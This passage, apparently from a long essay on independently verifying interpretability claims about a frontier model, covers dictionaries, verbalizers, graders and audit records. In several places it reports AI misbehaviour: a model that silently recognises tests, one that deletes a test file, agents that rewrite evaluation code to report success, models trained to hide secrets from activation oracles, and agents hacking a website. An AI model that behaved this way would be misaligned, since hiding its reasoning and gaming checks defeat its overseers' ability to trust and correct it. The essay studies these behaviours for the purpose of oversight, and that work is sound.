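where $v_\ell$ is that layer's direction and $c$ is a single scaling factor, set from the average activation size in the middle layer. Because $c$ is the same everywhere, the directions keep their relative lengths. A reviewer who instead scaled each layer's direction to a standard length would push too hard at some layers and too gently at others, and might see no effect or garbled text. A strength of 0.1 also means something different in Anthropic's experiment on credential searches, where the unit was the average activation size at the one layer being steered. The reviewer should ask for the vectors as applied, after scaling, along with all the control directions, since the size of the effect depends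 on what Anthropic compared it with.

### What a dictionary consists of

A dictionary has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction $d_i$. The offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are also learned. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Training minimises

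$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \, S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ penalises dense descriptions and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. In the standard version, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. TopK dictionaries enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the $K$ largest strengths for each activation.

To re-run a dictionary analysis, the reviewer needs both matrices, both offsets, the layer, the exact form of $\sigma$ and any normalisation applied to $h$. With the decoder alone, a reviewer could steer with a feature's direction but could not tell which texts activate it. The wrong $\sigma$ would activate the wrong features. For example, replacing TopK with plain ReLU in a dictionary with $K = 64$ would activate every feature with a positive score instead of only the 64 highest.

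A reviewer can't tell from any of these numbers what a feature means, and a label such as "unsafe and risky code" may be wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored labels by whether they predicted which new texts would activate the feature. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. A plausible label is also weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, since other researchers have produced plausible labels for features in dictionaries trained on language models with random weights. The reviewer therefore needs the example texts, the instructions given to whoever wrote the labels, and the feature's number in the dictionary, so that someone else can label the feature without seeing the original label.

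A dictionary's training text determines which features can form. Anthropic tested this on the auditing-game model whose hidden objective was to exploit its reward process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a dictionary for it on generic text. The dictionary had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models. Earlier work had found that an AI investigator could uncover the objective with a dictionary whose training text included documents about those errors, but not with one whose training text left them out. A reviewer who trains a new dictionary on different text may therefore miss a feature because of the text rather than the model.

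### Why two training runs give different features

A dictionary's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity. It doesn't require the features to be the ones the model uses, or to be the same across training runs.

Reordering a dictionary's features, with their rows and columns moved together, leaves every reconstruction the same. Researchers allow for differences in order by matching each feature in one dictionary to its closest counterpart in another.

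Other differences remain after the matching. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for insults, with direction $d$. Another dictionary could have two features with the same direction $d$, one active on insults in English and the other on insults in French. At most one of them is active on any text, so $\hat{h}$, $\sum_i f_i$ and the number of active features are unchanged, and the loss is the same for both dictionaries. But a dictionary of fixed size has to give up something else to make room for the extra feature, so one run may split insults and lose a feature for legal citations, while another keeps a single feature for each.

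A dictionary can also cut the same region of activations along different lines. Suppose the activations in some region are spread evenly in all directions of a plane, so that rotating them by $R$ leaves their distribution unchanged. Setting the offsets aside, the average loss obeys

$$\mathcal{L}(W_{\text{enc}} R^\top, \, R \, W_{\text{dec}}) = \mathcal{L}(W_{\text{enc}}, \, W_{\text{dec}})$$

so rotating the whole set of feature directions by any angle gives an equally good dictionary. Real activations are not perfectly even, but when they are close to it, the random starting weights can decide which way the features point.

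Even when one dictionary is best, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the non-convex loss, which has many local minima, so where training ends depends on where it starts.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dictionary trained on part of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it under four conditions. Both runs must use the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and both samples must represent the same population of activations. Training must approach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. A developer can meet the first two conditions by sharing its training recipe and data, but it cannot supply the other two, because they depend on how well training works and on the geometry of the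 activations.

### How much two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The shared fraction was 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model, and 42% in a dictionary of about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

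Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features had good labels. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 in one run, but its nearest partner in the other run was a vague feature for characters embedded in longer words.

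These results contradicted earlier ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described its training runs as robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose acknowledge previous reports of more than 90% overlap on GPT-2. They attribute the difference to the earlier dictionaries being smaller and using ReLU, and their tests support this. ReLU dictionaries shared more features than TopK ones even at the same sparsity, and overlap fell as dictionaries grew but rose with longer training.

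Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the decoder direction of any feature there met the same 0.7 cosine threshold. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. Their matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and their dictionaries are smaller, so the 75% figure does not disprove the 30% figure.

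The unstable features, which rarely recurred across seeds, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels mostly described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the lower activity, but the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's next-word predictions. Across seeds, however, the unstable features together occupied the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the region occupied by the stable features. That is what one would expect if each run divided the region differently.

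More training data also raises the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries on the open model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. After training on 5 million activations, 2% of features strictly matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. So a reviewer can't use good reconstruction as evidence that a smaller run has recovered the developer's features.

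Anthropic has not said how many features its Mythos Preview dictionary has. If overlap keeps falling with size, two such dictionaries could overlap less than those for the small models in these studies, but nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

### When the rebuilt dictionary lacks the feature

Suppose Anthropic gives a reviewer its recipe and training text for the Mythos Preview dictionary. The reviewer trains a new dictionary with a different seed and looks for the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which Anthropic steered with in its credential-search experiment, but finds no feature with that label or a similar one.

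A feature's absence from a rebuilt dictionary is weak evidence about the model. At the overlap Paulo and Belrose found on Llama, about seven in ten features would be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same model and data. More rebuilds help, but only if the chance of a feature reappearing is fairly high. If a feature has a 30% chance of reappearing in each run, five rebuilds will all miss it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). If it has a 75% chance, they will all miss it about once in a thousand times. Each rebuild should have its own seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used one seed for every dictionary in a published collection for its Gemma models, and they suspect that this produced some of the good matches others had reported between those dictionaries.

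A feature's label gives some evidence of whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features more often have labels about phrases and meanings, and that GPT-5 could predict stability from the label alone with 88% accuracy. "Unsafe and risky code" seems to describe a stable feature, so its absence would be more surprising than the absence of a feature for, say, a capital letter after a bracket. But the features in that study came from GPT-2, so the result is not a safe basis for conclusions about a frontier model.

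The absence weakens any claim that the model has one dedicated unit for risky code. It doesn't affect the claim that pushing activations along a particular direction changes how the model looks for credentials, because Anthropic tested that claim on the direction itself. Three checks can tell the reviewer more.

The quickest is to look for the nearest feature. The reviewer takes the original decoder direction $d$ and computes its cosine with every direction $d'_j$ in the new dictionary. A cosine above 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance (random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.04) and suggests that the feature is there under another label. But a cosine of 0.7 still leaves about half of the direction unexplained, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the reviewer should also compare which texts activate the two features. If no single feature matches, the concept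 may have been split, and the reviewer can look for a small set $A$ of new features that together approximate the old direction:

$$\min_{c} \; \Big\| d - \sum_{j \in A} c_j d'_j \Big\|^2$$

The set of features used to reproduce a direction has to be small. A dictionary usually has many more features than an activation has dimensions, so a large enough set can reproduce any direction, including a meaningless one. Fitting random directions in the same way shows how good a fit to expect by chance.

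A direct probe does not depend on any dictionary. The reviewer writes pairs of coding tasks that differ in whether the code is risky, takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, and tests whether that direction separates new examples. If it does, the model represents the distinction at that layer. The test examples need to vary in wording and format, because otherwise the probe may only detect the names of debugging tools, as Devbunova's probe detected the format of an exam. If a careful probe fails at that layer, that is better evidence against the finding than a missing feature, because the probe is built to detect this property, while a dictionary has a limited number of features, which are trained to reduce its loss.

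The reviewer then repeats Anthropic's steering test to check whether the direction has the reported effect. This means applying the original direction to the same transcript, cut off at the same point, over the same range of strengths, and measuring how often the model searches for credentials and how often it refuses. If the results do not match the published curve, the checkpoint or settings probably differ, and the reviewer should resolve that before drawing conclusions from the new dictionary. If they do match, the reviewer can repeat the test with the nearest new feature, the probe direction and some random controls. If the new feature and the probe direction give similar curves, the finding does not depend on the original feature. If only the original direction produces the effect, the effect is specific to that direction, and the label "unsafe and risky code" probably does not fully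 describe it.

A reviewer needs the original decoder direction to run the nearest-feature and steering checks. Without it, a reviewer whose own dictionary lacks the feature has almost no way to interpret that negative result.

Anthropic's dictionary showed no grading feature when Mythos Preview deleted a test file, though a related feature, for self-aware rule-breaking, was active. Anthropic blamed the dictionary for the gap, which is fair given how unstable dictionaries are. A reviewer should be able to discount a gap for the same reason, and neither side can treat a missing feature as decisive. The system card reports neither a direct probe for grading on this transcript nor a steering test of whether the thought of a grader influenced the model. A probe might detect only what the model had just read, because the task's instructions told it that most of its reward depended on passing the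 tests.

### What an explainer model needs, and how it can mislead

An explainer model is harder to share than a dictionary because it is itself a language model. To use Anthropic's verbalizer, a reviewer needs its weights, the layer the activations must come from, the fixed prompt that asks for a description, and a scaling constant. Anthropic scales each activation to a standard length, multiplies it by the constant, and inserts it at a placeholder in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer is noticeably sensitive to this constant, and they suggest the 75th percentile of activation sizes at that layer as a rule of thumb. A reviewer who has the weights but guesses the constant may get worse descriptions and blame the verbalizer.

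The verbalizer samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce a different description each time. The reviewer needs the sampling settings and preferably the original descriptions. With those descriptions, the reviewer could tell whether a different count comes from the verbalizer or from the grader that reads its output.

A reviewer can use the training data to see where the descriptions might be biased. In the first stage of training, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries written by Claude. Early runs that skipped this stage sometimes degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The instructions for the summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text snippet, and suggested describing features such as signals of genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. If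 the Mythos Preview verbalizer was trained the same way, its training encouraged remarks about the kind of text it was given, and "safety evaluation context" is one such remark. It might reflect the model's recognition of a test, or a habit the verbalizer learned from those instructions. Rebuilding the verbalizer with differently worded instructions could help tell which.

A verbalizer's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. On the auditing-game model, a verbalizer trained just before the middle layer mentioned the hidden objective. One trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though it often named specific biases that followed from the objective. Mentions of the objective also spiked about halfway through the verbalizer's training, for reasons Anthropic doesn't understand. Because snapshots of the same verbalizer can give different rates, the reviewer needs the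 one that produced the published rate.

Anthropic suggests some checks on individual descriptions. A reviewer who also has the reconstructor can delete a claim from a description and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting a true claim does more harm on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is noisy in individual cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbalizer's descriptions are generally consistent with the features active in a dictionary, although its claims are often too specific to compare directly.

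A reviewer also needs the exact questions put to any Activation Oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles with a simple training recipe, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request for help with electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A direct question also reveals what the researcher is looking for, and the oracle can produce a plausible answer from that alone.

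Explainer models can also leave out what they should report. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without ever saying it. They then trained oracles by the same procedure, varying only which model supplied the activations. Surprisingly, an oracle trained on the activations of the model hiding "leaf" was especially bad at finding "leaf" there. On the models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time.

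A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word well above chance, but the oracle gave it a low probability in its answer. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of that probability. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested the oracles on a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracles tended to miss only "leaf" and the "moon" oracles only "moon". One plausible reason is that each oracle learned to ignore its secret because the secret was present in nearly all of its training activations and so did not help with any particular question.

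The experiment covers one small model and artificial secrets, and the differences were much smaller when Bersia and Gaintseva trained the models to refuse questions about the secret. In Anthropic's auditing game, by contrast, the verbalizer reported the model's hidden objective even though it started as a copy of that model and learned from its activations. The results may differ because verbalizers are trained to support reconstruction and oracles to answer questions. But a verbalizer could still fail in the same way, because the reconstructor can learn to add a property that every activation shares, even if the description never mentions it.

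Training a new explainer model on the disputed checkpoint could give it a blind spot for the disputed property, if that property is present almost everywhere in the model. It is safer for a reviewer to train a second explainer on an earlier or more ordinary version and compare the two. Anthropic says its verbalizers seem to carry over between versions of a model, though it has not studied this carefully. The Mythos Preview count could be too low because of a blind spot or too high because the verbalizer over-infers, and the published evidence does not show which error is larger.

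Outsiders can learn how verbalizers fail by practising on open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, lets visitors query the verbalizers Anthropic released for some of these models and links to code for training new ones.

### The developer's tools or new ones

The main argument for using the original tools is that a published number depends partly on the tool that produced it. Nobody yet knows how much the rates normally differ between two honestly trained verbalizers for the same frontier model. A developer can always blame a failed reproduction on the reviewer's tools, and given the results on dictionary seeds, it would often have a good case. Using the original tools rules out that explanation. It also takes much less compute than training new ones.

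Re-running an experiment with the original tools repeats any faults in them, and the developer chooses which tools to share. It may have trained several dictionaries, or saved many snapshots of a verbalizer, and published the result from the one that showed it most clearly. That need not be dishonest, since researchers naturally prefer the tool that seems to work best, but a reviewer who receives only that tool can't check how well the others show the result.

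New tools can expose both problems, provided the reviewer knows how much disagreement to expect. To show this, the developer could train several dictionaries with different seeds and publish how often each feature it relies on reappeared. For a verbalizer, it could report the disputed rate from two or three training runs. If the developer hasn't done this, it can't say how much its finding depends on the particular run, and a reviewer's conflicting result should count for more.

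I would give the original tools priority because they let a reviewer interpret results from rebuilt ones, as the missing-feature case shows. For a finding that matters, though, they aren't enough by themselves. A developer may object that its tools are trade secrets and that a verbalizer is close to being a copy of the model. The developer could address much of this objection by running the tools itself and returning their outputs, as long as the reviewer can choose the inputs and obtain the original feature directions in some form.

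| Tool | Re-run | Rebuild | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Direction, layer, token position, rescaling, threshold | Training pairs | New examples with known answers, in varied formats |
| Steering direction | Scaled vectors for every layer, strength, controls | Prompt pairs and scaling rule | The reviewer's own directions and controls |
| Dictionary | Encoder, decoder, offsets, activation function, normalisation, layer, feature numbers and labels | Training text, size and loss settings, several new seeds, and the original decoder for matching | A direct probe, and steering with it |
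| Explainer model | Weights, prompt, layer, scaling constant, sampling settings, grader instructions | Early summaries and the instructions for them, training text, training code | Cases with known answers, run through the original explainer |

If Anthropic were to open up only one of its tools, it should be the verbalizer, which produced the 6.5% figure.

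## Prompts, transcripts and training data

A reviewer who has the right checkpoint and Anthropic's own verbalizer still needs data to run them on. A finding like the 6.5% depends on four sets of data: the test scenarios, the transcripts of everything the model did in them (including those that showed nothing), the examples researchers used to build and label their tools, and the model's training data. Anthropic has published only excerpts of these.

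### The scenarios

According to the system card, Anthropic wrote about 1,150 short scenario descriptions for its audit, mostly by hand, and had two AI investigators pursue each one, for about 2,300 investigations per model. Each investigator improvises from the description rather than using a fixed list of prompts. It writes the system prompt, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A reviewer who reruns the audit from the same descriptions will therefore get different conversations, and needs the original transcripts to recount the 6.5%. Rerunning the audit would show how much the rate varies between runs.

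To run a new audit, the reviewer also needs the investigator models and the library of background material they used. One investigator was a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails, and the other was Mythos Preview itself, which Anthropic found far better at drawing out worrying behaviour in realistic scenarios. Anthropic reports that the choice of investigator changed its precise findings but not the overall trends between models. Realism should affect how often a model suspects it is being tested, so the rate of test awareness could easily differ between the two halves of the audit. Anthropic published one figure for this rate and did not state whether it covers both halves.

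Some scenarios continue real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos Preview had done something reckless. Anthropic concedes that this creates a bias, because a new model that was equally reckless in other situations would look safer. It expects the bias to be small and mainly to favour Sonnet 4.6, whose sessions it did not use. If each transcript is labelled with its source, a reviewer can check this by scoring those scenarios separately.

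### What 6.5% is a percentage of

A rate over many scenarios is a weighted average:

$$p = \sum_s w_s \, p_s$$

$w_s$ is the share of turns that come from scenario type $s$, and $p_s$ is the rate of silent awareness within that type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extreme scenarios supply 10% of turns and have a rate of 40%, while ordinary ones have a rate of 2.8%, so the average is 6.5%. If Anthropic had made extreme scenarios 20% of turns instead, the average would be 10.2% for the same model. Anthropic found that rates varied a lot between scenarios, but it published neither the weights nor the rates for each type.

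Rewinding complicates the count further. An investigator can go back to an early turn and continue the conversation in a dozen different ways, so all twelve branches share the same opening. If the verbalizer flags a turn in that opening, the turn could count once or twelve times. Anthropic does not say which rule it used.

The rate of silent awareness depends heavily on whether it is counted by branch or by turn. About 28.7% of branches contained some silent awareness, against 6.5% of turns. If flagged turns were scattered at random, these rates would fit branches about five turns long, since $1 - 0.935^5 \approx 0.285$. If awareness persists once it starts, the branches must be longer, with the flagged turns concentrated in a minority of conversations. Anyone with the verdict for each turn could tell these two cases apart in minutes.

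The excluded transcripts could matter most. Anthropic's AI judge removed audits based on the scenario description and the system prompt, so it could miss an investigator that mentioned a test later, while playing the user. If 5% of the remaining turns came after such a remark and the verbalizer flagged 90% of them, those turns would account for 4.5 of the 6.5 percentage points. Most of the "silent awareness" would then come from the model having read that it was in a test.

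The control has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Seven flagged turns out of about 2,700 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 0.5% if the seven are independent. If all seven came from one odd session, the control contains a single false alarm, and the range means very little.

None of this matters much for a weaker claim. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the analysis. A few verified incidents may be enough to show that a dangerous action happens at all. Similarly, a reviewer needs only one good transcript to confirm that Mythos Preview has at least once recognised a test without saying so, and Anthropic printed four candidates. To confirm that it does so in 6.5% of turns, the reviewer needs all the transcripts.

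Nobody can read all the transcripts closely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests combining random samples with deliberate ones, such as runs that ended in errors or finished suspiciously fast. It also suggests sampling by score and reading a few turns on either side of an interesting moment. For the Mythos count, the reviewer should start with a random sample of turns that the grader marked as showing nothing, and read the verbalizer's descriptions of them. If 300 such descriptions contain no missed case, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the grader missed fewer than 1% of these unflagged turns (the general rule is $3/n$). Unflagged turns made up 83% of the total, so misses could add at most about 0.8 percentage points to the rate.

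### How much the grader decides

A measured rate can change when only the grader does. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases in which an open model had changed its answer to match a hint planted in the question. The graders checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A list of 38 text patterns found that it did in 74.4% of cases, the same patterns backed by a panel of three AI judges in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone in 69.7%.

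The gap was larger for some types of hint than in the totals. When the hint was a user's own opinion, the panel method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 of the 885 cases where they disagreed, only the panel method found one. Young attributes this to the methods interpreting the same question differently. The patterns match any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

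Young also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is what two graders with those rates would reach by chance. On the opinion hints the two graders agreed 56.5% of the time, but chance alone would give 53.7%, so $\kappa$ is only 0.06. A reviewer should ask for kappa whenever the property is rare. Two graders that each flag 7% of turns at random will agree on 87% of them.

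The grading for Mythos Preview had the same ambiguity. In one of Anthropic's printed examples, the model plays a consumer assistant that has to slip undisclosed advertising into cooking advice, and the verbalizer describes the scene as "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity". A lenient grader could count that as awareness of a test, while a strict one could reject it because the phrase gives the scene's subject without showing whether the model takes the scene for a test. Without the grader's instructions, an outsider cannot tell which standard produced the 6.5%.

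The reviewer needs the grading model's name, version and prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) compared 60 designs for AI judges, all with similar accuracy (92.7% to 98.3%). On near-agreement items, though, some models passed none and another passed all. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the pass rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. High accuracy on clear cases therefore gives little assurance about Anthropic's grader, which put 9.4% of turns in the ambiguous category.

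A reviewer also needs to know what the grader saw. When Anthropic checked the model's written responses for mentions of testing, it gave the grader the full context. Anthropic does not state whether the grader of the verbalizer's descriptions had that context. If that grader did, an obviously staged scenario might have influenced how it read a vague description.

### The record to ask for

Kirgis and colleagues say a complete log contains everything the agent received before it acted, each step it took, and its final output with the grading. They want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision because grading is often a source of error. In one of their examples, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They also warn that the instructions an agent saw may be spread across several pieces of software, which makes them hard to reconstruct afterwards.

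For a disputed interpretability finding, the request might look like this:

| Record | Contents | What it could reveal about the 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts and configuration files | Analysis code, scenario descriptions, investigator instructions and library, sampling settings, checkpoint hash | A mismatch between the published method and what ran |
| Log of runs | Every run with its date, versions and results, including abandoned runs | Whether Anthropic had several figures to choose from |
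| Exclusions | Each removed transcript, the rule that removed it, the judge's prompt and reason | Announced tests that stayed in, or awkward cases that went out |
| Grading record | Grader model, exact prompt, the text it saw, its verdict on each turn | How far a stricter or looser standard moves the rate |
| Tool-building examples | Concepts searched for, contrast prompts, every candidate feature and its result | How many candidates showed nothing |

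The numbers should add up. Every transcript that Anthropic generated should appear once, as counted, excluded for a stated reason, or failed.

The record should include candidate features that failed, because a reviewer needs to know how many were tested to interpret the steering results. In its work on destructive actions, Anthropic tested "a large panel of candidate features" and reported three groups with reliable effects. If the panel held 200 directions and each had a 5% chance of a spurious effect, about ten would pass by luck. Chance seldom produces groups that fit together as these do (calm made the model more destructive, while frustration and caution made it less so), but the size of the panel would still help a reviewer judge how surprising the result is. The record should also identify features that Anthropic added to its monitoring list after noticing them in particular transcripts,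 because those transcripts can't independently confirm them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Reviewers with inside access can ask for more, but they still depend on the developer for complete records. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Reviewers have little time to discover missing transcripts on such a short visit, which is a good reason to ask for the log of runs at the start.

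The records may also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that modified evaluation code to report success regardless of how they had performed. A transcript the model could write to is weak evidence about the model, so the reviewer should check it against logs the model could not modify.

Software can help reviewers handle the volume of transcripts. *Transect* (2026) describes a package that turns long agent transcripts into reports that link each claim to its source and help evaluators see where the records are incomplete. Its developers call their example analysis descriptive. Confirming a trend would require repeated runs and independent expert labels.

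### When the reviewer needs training data

A reviewer can do much of the checking without training data. A feature labelled "testing" might be active because the model treats its own situation as a test or because it is reading an article about tests, and the transcript usually shows which. When Anthropic monitored features during training, it discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A reviewer needs only the transcripts to repeat that sorting.

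The reviewer needs training data to investigate where the feature came from. Ordinary text about exams, software tests and AI evaluations is enough to give the model a feature for the topic of testing. The claim that the feature represents a goal of pleasing the tester is stronger. Evidence for it might include training episodes in which the model detected a grader, acted on that and was rewarded, along with a change in the feature's effect on behaviour over the same period. If the reviewer found no such episodes, and steering the feature changed only how much the model talked about tests, the feature would more plausibly represent just the topic.

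Anthropic discloses that it inadvertently applied some training incentives to the content of Mythos Preview's reasoning text. If those incentives discouraged remarks about testing, they might explain why the model wrote so little about it, and written mentions would be a poor guide to what it noticed. The card doesn't establish whether they did. To check, a reviewer would need the affected episodes and the rule used to score them.

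A third possibility is that the model had seen the tests before. Anthropic keeps its internal scenarios private because published scenarios could end up in the training data of future models, which would then recognise that they were being tested. If Mythos Preview's training data already contained near copies of the audit scenarios, the 6.5% would partly measure familiarity, and the rate on unfamiliar tests could be lower.

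The reviewer can investigate all of this without a copy of the training data. When Anthropic struggled to explain through internal features why some misbehaviour grew during post-training, it searched the training data for key phrases and commands from that behaviour, and in some cases found data that had specifically reinforced it. A reviewer could supply phrases from the audit scenarios for a similar search and ask for the number of matches at each training stage, with a random sample of the matching passages. To confirm that the search works, the reviewer should include some phrases known to appear in widely used public text and some nonsense phrases.

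Searching training data for exact matches misses paraphrases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need, among other things, to be able to run prompt-based classifiers over training data to estimate how often similar incidents occurred. The same technique could count episodes in which a model mentions a grader. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the data and seeing how the behaviour changes, which requires retraining the model.

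Random samples of the whole dataset are likely to miss the relevant material because it is rare. If one document in 100,000 resembles an audit scenario, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Charnock and colleagues put "controlled querying of datasets" in their most generous category of disclosure. The lower categories, which cover things like excluded topics and the proportion of dual-use material, were designed for judging dangerous capabilities, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from them about test recognition. For this kind of dispute, a narrow search of the dataset is more useful than a broad description of it, and discloses less.

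### User conversations, hazardous content and licensed text

Anthropic took its control transcripts from internal use, which avoided the problem of customer privacy. A better control would include real high-stakes conversations, but most of those belong to users. To study a different question, the model's apparent mood, Anthropic analysed conversations from its external access program with Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying usage data. However, Anthropic's aggregate mood monitoring, which also covered internal use, missed cases in which the model gave up on a task and refused to continue. Anthropic learned of them from user reports.

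For the control, the developer could run the verbalizer and the agreed grader on user conversations without moving them from where they are stored, and release only the counts. The reviewer would choose the sampling rule and read a sample from users who had consented. Consenting users may differ from the rest, but comparing the two groups' counts would show whether they differ on this measure.

Hazardous content is easier to handle. One of Anthropic's scenarios is about buying enriched uranium, and others may elicit more dangerous material. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive material that isn't core to the results, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. A reviewer can judge most exclusions and gradings from a redacted transcript, but re-running the experiment requires the original text, because changing the prompt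 changes the activations. The developer can keep the originals on its own machines and run the analysis there. It should also list what it redacted. METR's report includes a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A developer may also hold training text under licences that forbid sharing it. Releasing only match counts and short excerpts avoids most of this problem. Releasing saved activations may not avoid it, because someone might be able to recover part of the text from them.

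Brundage and colleagues propose AI-written summaries or analyses for material too sensitive to share directly. These could work for a first look, but if the developer's own model writes them, the reviewer is relying on another unchecked grader when the dispute is already about graders.

Outsiders can see this kind of data in other regulated industries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms with access to all relevant data, and that outside assessments of high-risk medical devices often cover training data. But these reviews check legal compliance, and nobody has a comparable legal duty to help settle a disputed interpretability result.

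### Prompts the developer has not seen

Anthropic's reason for hiding its scenarios applies equally to the reviewer's prompts. A developer who can read the prompts might train on stored traffic that contains them, train on them in a well-meant attempt to fix a failure they exposed, or write new training examples that resemble them. The next model may then pass the test because it was trained on the prompts or on similar examples.

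Anthropic used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to compare an early Mythos Preview with other developers' models, running 362 investigations per model. The Claude models showed more evaluation awareness than the others. Anybody can repeat that comparison, but the scenarios are public, so later models may have been trained on them.

A reviewer should ask for a written promise that the developer will not train on the prompts or the replies, will delete both by a set date, and will limit access to named staff. To check the promise, the reviewer can put a unique random string in every prompt and later request a search for it in the training data. This catches careless copying, but not a developer that strips the strings out or one whose staff remember the gist of a prompt and write something similar. Technical protection can go further. One pilot used a secure enclave to hide the prompts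 from the developer during the run.

The developer can fairly object that it can't answer a result from prompts it has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, and want audit criteria protected against gaming. Splitting the prompts can serve both aims. Before the test, the reviewer publishes a hash of the full set, which later proves that nobody swapped prompts after seeing the results. Once the results are final, the reviewer gives the developer a randomly chosen half, with transcripts, and keeps the other half for testing future models. If a later model recognises the released prompts as tests much more often than the withheld ones, the released prompts have probably reached its training data.

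## Compute, software and time

A reviewer who has the checkpoint, the tools and the transcripts still needs hardware and time to run them together. A re-run might occupy one server for an afternoon, while a full rebuild might occupy close to a hundred GPUs for weeks.

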